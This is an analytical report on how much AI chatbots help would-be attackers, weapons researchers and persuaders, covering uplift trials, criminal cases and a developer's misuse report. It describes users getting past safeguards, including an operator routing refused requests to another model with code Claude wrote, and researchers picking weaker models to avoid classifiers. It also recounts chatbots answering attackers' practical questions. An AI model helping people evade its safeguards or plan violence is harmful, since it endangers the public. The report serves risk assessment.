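Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms. They add that training material is widely available and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

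The eight-week trial supports part of this. More than half of the novices who had only the internet and no teacher learned to keep human cells alive over several generations. But hardly anyone completed all the core tasks, and Active Site notes that the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Students on degree courses and in competitions have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, so their success is weak evidence about a person working alone and in secret.

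Jia and colleagues repeat a useful distinction from earlier research between knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, manual skill, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. A language model could plausibly supply much of the first kind, especially if it was trained on many accounts of failed experiments. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly claims that models can help replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. A model can describe a hand movement but can't practise it for the user. It is also a poor substitute for a team whose members are used to working together, which may be much of what the state programmes lacked.

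Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial does not refute this, since a motivated attacker may try harder than a paid student and have more than eight weeks. But the participants also had guidance, and very few of them got results with it.

The two sides agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether a dangerous project requires it. Historians can study only past programmes, most of them ambitious state efforts, and these may tell us little about the simplest possible attack. SecureBio's scientists know which techniques such an attack would need, but they can't publish the details that would let outsiders check their reasoning.

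An operator who lacks manual skill might also get around the barrier by finding someone who has it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a case that neither kind of trial has tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and sends it to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The trial's manual obstacles would largely disappear, and success would depend mostly on the quality of the design. The operator would need to deceive the people who did the work or find willing accomplices, and would risk discovery either way.

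### Repeating the trial

No published laboratory trial has yet tested novices with the models of 2026. The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models. METR, which worked on the original with Active Site, has drawn some practical lessons about how to do that.

The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks also need replacing when models become too capable for them. Staffing the trial was harder than funding it, because four staff had to work on it for over a year. Once the participants are in place, letting some of them use an additional model costs little.

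Timing is a more serious problem. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The trials would show whether those tests accurately predict what people can do with the models. METR also wants researchers to start designing trials with expert participants, which are harder to run but cover a different threat. It wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

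This kind of schedule leaves some risk between trials, so METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

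## Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

Unlike trial volunteers, real attackers want to hurt people, and since 2025 police have recovered chatbot conversations from several of them. But each attack happens only once, so investigators have to imagine how it would have gone without the chatbot. The usual test is whether an ordinary web search would have helped the attacker just as much.

A chatbot could give an attacker information, help turn it into a plan, or encourage an intention the attacker already has. Comparing a chatbot to a search engine works well for information but less well for planning, because a search engine doesn't adapt its results to someone's target and budget. For encouragement, a friend or an online forum is a better comparison.

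### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The truck, which he had filled with fireworks and fuel, then exploded. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage.

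Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, and where he could legally buy fireworks. He also asked how to buy a phone anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, though Scripps News reported that he asked about a gun. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States where ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

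Livelsberger could probably have found most of this with a search engine, since shops and fireworks laws are easy to look up. He evidently used the web too, as The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion* notes that police recovered his internet searches along with his chat history. He also had military training, two deployments to Afghanistan and enough money for guns and a rented truck. In his notes, he gave his motives as grief for dead comrades, guilt over people he had killed and despair about the country.

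ChatGPT may have saved him time, since he bought the guns only five days before the attack. It doesn't seem to have given him a good plan. On 31 December he still meant to attack a walkway at the Grand Canyon, and he had mistaken one of the explosive products he bought for another. Fortune (2025) reported the day after the explosion that McMahill thought the attacker had probably wanted to do more damage, but that the device was crude and the truck's steel sides absorbed much of its force.

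### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, died when he detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast injured others and gutted the clinic, though its embryos survived. Bartkus believed people should not be born without their consent.

Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying Bartkus. The Justice Department alleges in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* that Park shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives, then stayed with him for two weeks from 25 January, while the two ran experiments in a garage. It also alleges that Bartkus used an AI chat application three days before Park arrived to research how to make powerful explosions.

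Both men seem to have started long before that conversation. Park began buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*). Police also found handwritten notes on explosives in his home. A YouTube channel that apparently belonged to Bartkus had videos going back at least six years, several of which seem to show tests of homemade devices (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025, *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube*). The two met on forums for people who shared their beliefs, so the motive didn't come from a chatbot either.

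The application could still have made the bomb more powerful. Officials called the aftermath possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, and Bartkus's conversation with the application was about getting the biggest blast. But as of June 2025 investigators had not conclusively established what the bomb was made of, so it is hard to tell whether he used anything he learned from it. He also had a collaborator, a stock of materials and years of apparent practice, each of which probably mattered more than one conversation.

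### The Florida State University shooting

Police say that on 17 April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, killed two people near the student union and wounded five or six more (reports differ). Prosecutors have charged him with murder and attempted murder.

A local television station obtained the alleged Florida State shooter's ChatGPT logs from the state attorney's office. On the morning of the shooting, he asked about self-worth and expressed suicidal thoughts, then asked practical questions about firearms, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. He asked when the student union was busiest and what happens to school shooters. About three minutes before the first shot, ChatGPT told him how to operate one of his guns, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU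 school shooting* (2026).

Any student could find out when the union was busy by going there for lunch, and he could have learned how the gun worked from a short video. The chatbot's last answer is the most likely to have made a difference, because he had little time to look elsewhere, but it concerned a shotgun. Investigators say he used both a shotgun and a handgun, while an Associated Press account mentions only the handgun.

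ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that the suspect asked ChatGPT how many victims a shooting usually needs to get media attention, then suggested a number of victims at FSU. It told him a shooting on that scale would almost certainly get national coverage. A search engine would have found articles about past shootings, but it would not have confirmed that the attack he described was big enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers and did not encourage harm. The answer was probably accurate, but it could still encourage someone who wants attention.

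### Whether public information can still help

OpenAI similarly said that the information in the Las Vegas and FSU cases was already public. That doesn't settle whether ChatGPT helped. Novices answering written biology questions did much better with models than with the internet alone, even though many of the answers were presumably online.

The attackers' questions were much easier, though. Finding out where to buy fireworks doesn't take an expert adviser, and a chatbot does not appear to have made the attack possible in any of the three cases. The cases therefore do little to support the claim that models will give ability to people who have only the motive, but they are also weak evidence against it, because the claim is mainly about attacks that take far more skill than a shooting.

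Chatbots might help attackers more by saving them effort than by supplying facts. An undecided person may give up if every step requires an evening of reading, but continue if each answer takes a few seconds. The logs can't show how often this happens.

People can also use a chatbot to rehearse an intention. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said that a teenager charged with murdering his mother and younger brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (Tsui and Riess, 2026) reports that the court entered a plea of not guilty. If the allegation is true, the stories might have strengthened an intention, expressed one he already had, or done neither. People wrote violent fantasies in notebooks before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can continue the story for them.

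### What the states allege

Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the FSU logs. Under state law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as responsible as the person who commits it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

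On 1 June, Florida also became the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI, and it named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state alleges negligence, unfair trade practices, and violations of public nuisance and product liability law. According to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026), the state says the company hid serious risks and sold a product that facilitates and encourages violence.

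Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions and helps people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous.

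OpenAI denies responsibility for the FSU shooting and says it shared information with police on its own initiative. In a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, the company argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It told the eight states that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it will keep adding safeguards. Protections for teenagers would not have applied to the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, who were 37 and 25.

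The logs offer some support for the states' claim that ChatGPT facilitated violence, at least in the sense that it answered questions from someone who then allegedly killed people. The claim that it encouraged violence depends much more on how one reads the conversations. Neither claim, even if true, would establish that people would have been safer without the answers, and a court might hold a company liable without deciding how much difference its product made.

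Uthmeier also wants OpenAI to alert police when users seek information about committing violent acts. ChatGPT had received suicidal statements and questions about shootings from the same person on the same morning, which made the warning signs easier to connect than scattered search engine queries. But even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people, because so few users are planning attacks. If a service had a billion users, ten of whom were about to attack someone, a detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the rest would give police about 10,000 names, only ten of them attackers. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would have to read a lot of private conversations.

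### Why the cases give no uplift figure

These cases have no control group. Crime reports don't include people who asked a chatbot for help, were refused and gave up, or people who abandoned a plan because the advice was useless. Attackers who did get help may also leave no record of it if they delete the conversations or run an open-weight model on a private computer.

Some attackers will have used a chatbot by coincidence, because more than a billion people use one. Suppose 60% of people similar to the attackers in age and background use chatbots. About 12 of 20 attackers would then be users even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

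If 15 of the 20 attackers used chatbots, their odds of use would be 3 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 (60%) for similar people, an odds ratio of 2. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.5, even if the 60% figure were exact. A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't establish the cause. People planning something tend to look things up, so attackers might use chatbots more than others do without getting any practical benefit.

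What an offender asked the chatbot also matters. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) concerns a man convicted over one of the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. A tally of criminals who used ChatGPT could easily include him. But a question about who is liable for a fire doesn't help anyone start one, even if it may be useful to a prosecutor.

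Researchers could compare the number of attacks before and after chatbots became common without reading anyone's logs, but this wouldn't detect a modest effect. In a country with about 30 comparable attacks a year, the number would typically vary by five or six in either direction by chance alone. If chatbots caused three extra attacks a year, it would take many years to distinguish the increase from that variation. Gun laws, policing and politics also affect the number.

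### Counts of plots and tests of chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova analyse twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the suspected planning.

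There are now too many cases to treat plotters' use of chatbots as a curiosity. The count can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many plots there were in total and how many of the plotters would have been using chatbots anyway. The count could also rise because police have learned to look for AI conversations.

Renard and colleagues also describe a University of Cambridge project in which researchers interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The militants said they used chatbots a lot, including to make explosive devices more powerful. Unlike seized phones, interviews let researchers ask what someone would have done without the model. But militants may exaggerate, and they may not know how much difference the advice made. They also belonged to an organisation with weapons and experienced fighters, so their answers may not apply to a lone attacker.

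Other researchers test the chatbots instead of studying attackers. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, tested 27 models with requests based on real terrorist use. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the more than 2,300 requests produced usable information. Open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

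Tech Against Terrorism describes the usable answers as "uplift", but its test measures how often models comply and doesn't compare their answers with search engine results. Investigators could make that comparison for real cases by putting an attacker's questions to a search engine and asking specialists to compare the results with the chatbot's answers, without knowing which came from which. This would better show whether the attacker could have found similar information without the chatbot, but it would reveal little about whether the conversation had kept the attacker from giving up.

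## Scientists and weapons engineers who used Claude

Some people who bring dangerous work to a chatbot already have training, colleagues and institutional support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes eleven such cases, five in biology and six in conventional weapons. None involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. These users needed less help than novices do, so a model may have added less, but they were far better able to use what it gave them.

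### The five biology cases

All five users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They hid their locations or used an intermediary. Anthropic withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

| Research | User | What Claude did | Model | What the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers planning work at a military institute | Edited research documents, after first refusing to help | Not stated | All requests for help with a grant application |
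| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Use of stronger models for this work |
| Orthopoxviruses | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application | Opus 5 | Nothing |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Not stated | Very little |
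| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports | Not stated | Very little |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, and the research would have made it more harmful.

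The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator set up the service to send another company's model any requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. If it did answer, Claude's refusals may have hindered the scientists very little.

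Anthropic blocked the first chikungunya requests, but the orthopoxvirus scientist got a complete application, and the venom and toxin research went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, not to stop research on new compounds that might become painkillers. Headlines, including that of Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped all this work.

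### Weeks with a weak model and an hour with a strong one

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease outside the lungs. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Research like this could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone make a dangerous strain.

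The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers guard its stronger ones against such requests. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. That seems to understate it, since Claude also helped design studies and decide which experiments to prioritise. But an experienced virologist could presumably have done these things unaided, and Anthropic says that neither model can do biology at an expert's level.

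The orthopoxvirus scientist used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, and the project aimed to find out how they disable the immune system. In about an hour, Claude drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if something went wrong. The classifiers allowed this because the project involved weakening the virus, although the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen its ability to disable the immune system.

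The two scientists wanted different things, and Anthropic doesn't say how good the application was or whether anyone funded it, so the cases don't show that a better model turned weeks of minor assistance into an hour of real science. An application is also only a plan. Suppose that writing one normally takes four weeks and the experiments take two years. Cutting the four weeks to an hour would shorten the project by about 4%. If only one application in five won funding, the scientist would normally spend 20 weeks writing for each funded project, and the same change would save about 16%. That would help a busy scientist, but the experiments would still take most of the time.

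### Whether anyone was building a weapon

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning.

The scientists might not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. This complicates the idea that the operator supplies the motive. In a programme like Biopreparat, the person using the model could sincerely want a vaccine, while the officials who wanted a weapon never used the model themselves. Searching the conversations for signs of malice would find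 nothing, because the person writing to the model had no malice.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, read the report before its release and described its subjects to Volz as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw it early and called it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to build pathogens.

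Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether or how the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who funds the work and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Another expert, who asked not to be named, said the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

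Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's, which goes further than Anthropic does. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. But every user in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to get around the restriction, so doing so reveals little about anyone's aims. The toxin researcher's behaviour is more suspicious, because that person told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official progress reports. Even so, a scientist might do this to protect unpublished work or follow a secrecy rule.

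Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. McPhillips describes all of them as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential, but it doesn't say how many. The search shows that scientists at these institutions use Claude, but it can't show how many of them work on weapons.

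An altered virus could also escape from a laboratory by accident, however sincere the scientist.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, because it's often impossible to tell what a scientist intends from their requests alone. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also recommends verifying users' identities, along with physical safeguards such as mandatory screening of DNA orders. Identity checks would keep out a reseller's anonymous customer but would do less to stop a well-qualified scientist who unknowingly works for a secret programme. They could also shut out many honest scientists in countries that Anthropic distrusts.

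### Software for people who already had rockets

Of the six conventional weapons cases, three come from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In four of the cases, the users were developing weapons or weapon control systems. Anthropic says these users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, and used Claude to build and refine the software.

The clearest example is a cell in northern Yemen. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the territory, and Volz thinks the context makes it clear that Anthropic means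 the Houthis.

The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human engineers to develop software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. Its members managed several copies of Claude like a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the members went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But a group with an adviser who can explain a failed test can use that explanation in its next attempt.

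The time this saves depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose a team needs ten test flights, with four weeks of work before each, and a model makes the software work seven times as fast. If three of the four weeks are software, each test takes 10 days instead of 28, and the whole series takes 100 days instead of 280. If only one week is software, each test takes 22 days and the series takes 220. A group with plenty of rockets and few programmers would therefore gain much more than one with plenty of programmers and few rockets.

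These numbers are invented. The real gain is unknown because Anthropic saw only part of the Yemeni programme, and there was no comparable cell working without Claude. A coding agent can run its program in a simulation and fix the errors, which supplies some of the persistence that a chatbot's user had to provide, but it still can't build or launch a rocket.

In one of the Russian cases, a small team, which Anthropic thinks was made up of freelancers, set out to build a swarm of armed drones. They designed the software to choose targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the group, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work and would have looked harmless if examined separately.

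Two of the Chinese cases also involved weapons development. One user, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, was designing a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for the Chinese navy, then repeatedly played a hostile reviewer to help the user improve it. Another user, apparently a military researcher, went through twelve versions of a software suite for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

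The remaining two users used Claude for office work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find intermediaries and draft emails that hid who would receive the goods. In briefings, the manager openly described the aim as avoiding European trade controls. In China, the head of a three-person team of defence analysts used Claude to gather public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. Anthropic points out that procurement is especially hard to police because each request for a price or a supplier looks routine.

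Banning accounts doesn't undo the help their users have already received. The Yemeni cell had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, and the Chinese user with the radar software had connected it to a model running on an internal network.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic sees only activity on its own platform, so it doesn't know what the same people asked other companies' models, did with open-weight models, or did in their laboratories and workshops. It also searched for activity linked to adversarial states, so a scientist doing identical research in a friendly country would be less likely to appear in its findings. The company chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found and says they aren't typical, so they can't show how common misuse is.

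Withholding names makes sense when the scientists may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Koblentz can't look up the publications of someone whose name and country are secret. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons, so there is no rival's account to compare with this one.

The company also had reasons to publish. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. A report about catching dangerous users makes its safeguards look valuable, and in the same report Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. According to McPhillips, Anthropic had called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models the day before publication, and frightening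 cases support that policy. DW reports that when the US government lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models, the terms included reporting any malicious activity to the government.

These interests are a reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretations, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic events, many of which embarrass the company. Anthropic admits that Claude wrote guidance software for a group that then fired a rocket, and that a banned operator returned within days. A company inventing stories to impress investors would probably have made its safeguards look more effective.

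Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with detecting the biology cases and making them public. Gounder reports that Inglesby was worried that the company did so voluntarily, because no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in the uncomfortable position of making value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. An independent body with access to the conversations could settle some of the arguments about intent that Anthropic's published summaries can't.

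### Experts, novices and the people in between

Most uplift trials have tested people with little training, but some biosecurity researchers think experts matter more. Experts know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and don't need a model to teach them laboratory technique. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a long project, it may have been helping specialists past particular obstacles for years. Developers who wait to tighten safeguards until novices succeed would then act too late.

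The existing trials fit this argument loosely. Trained biologists wrote much better virus protocols with Claude Mythos Preview, while novices in the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues gained little or nothing from mid-2025 models in laboratory work. But the trials used different models, and it is easier for a model to help someone write a protocol than grow cells. On written biology questions, novices improved more than threefold. Novices may often gain more than experts in relative terms, but experts may still reach a dangerous level first because they start much closer to it.

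The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has more than 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would be about 300 people in the general population and 0.2 among the biologists. The biologists would be the greater danger only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

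People with some training may matter more than experts or novices. Suppose AI enabled as many more people to make a virus as Righetti estimates, and they made attempts at the rates Righetti gives for each group without AI. Science and engineering graduates would then account for about 70% of the extra attempts, biologists with doctorates for about 10% and everyone else for about 20%. These inputs are guesses, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

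Counting individuals also leaves out states. Chan and colleagues suggest that well-resourced groups gain less in relative terms, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a state programme's from 50% to 60%, the novice's chance would rise tenfold and the state's only 1.2-fold, but the state would gain ten percentage points and the novice less than one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought that AI's chief threat was to lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

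The arguments about timing and numbers are compatible, because experts could be the first to gain a dangerous ability and novices could later account for most of the attacks. In that case, developers would want to test experts for early warning and novices to estimate how large the danger might become.

Trials so far have mostly tested novices. A literature review from mid-2026 found no trial that measured how much a model helps trained people in the laboratory, and none seems to have appeared since. Amazon's large planning trial deliberately avoided specialists. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and vetted each of the 2,000 or more who registered to make sure they met the limits on training.

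*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) is the closest thing to a study of experts, though it covered only work done at computers. It observed ten biologists, most of them doctoral researchers, as they used a Claude research tool on their own data about the location of cells and molecules in tissue. Each had a different task and there was no group without the tool, so the study can describe how they worked but not how much they gained. Chan and colleagues mention CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, but that success doesn't show how the same researchers would have done without help.

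Experts are scarce and vary widely, which makes them hard to test in separate groups. A crossover trial would compare each expert with themselves. Everyone would do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and half would start with the model. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, such a trial needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as one with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts could be enough where separate groups would need a hundred. The tasks would have to differ enough that people who started with the model couldn't apply what they had learned from it to the second task. Otherwise, the trial would underestimate how much the model helped.

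## Persuasion and influence operations

Unlike the cell in Yemen, which needed rockets as well as software, someone who wants to change people's minds needs mostly words, which language models produce easily. An operator chooses the aim and the audience, and the persuaded person later acts, perhaps by voting, giving money or repeating a claim. In between, the model only has to write a post or hold a conversation, so being bad at acting on its own limits it much less than it would in a laboratory.

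For persuasion to cause harm, people have to read the message, accept it and then act on it. Most experiments measure acceptance, and models are very good at achieving it. Leaving aside fraud, where the aim is money, evidence from real campaigns is mostly about whether anyone reads the message, and operators usually do badly at getting it read.

### Models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human persuader without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model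 about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract changes unrelated to persuasion.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's ability separately, they found nobody who reliably beat the models.

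In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

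Giving away part of a pound one has just received is still very easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an April 2026 paper, found that conversations with AI can also have sizeable effects on political behaviour. But effects on opinions and behaviour don't necessarily go together, so a model that changes many minds may not get many people to act.

### What makes a model persuasive

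The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

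The models therefore appear to use the same kind of rhetoric as a good debater, but with far more facts. The debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than five after it. Even the slowed-down models made more claims than that without persuading people any better, so the number of facts may not be the whole explanation. The experiment barred people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff a library of ready answers, which might close part of the gap.

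A larger study from the previous year had already pointed to information as the main ingredient. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 41% to 52% |
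| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 27% (from 8.3 to 10.6 points) |
| Selection of the most persuasive replies, in open models | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies and the second chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the much larger GPT-4o in a 2024 version. An operator can therefore have a persuasive model without using the best one or getting a developer's permission.

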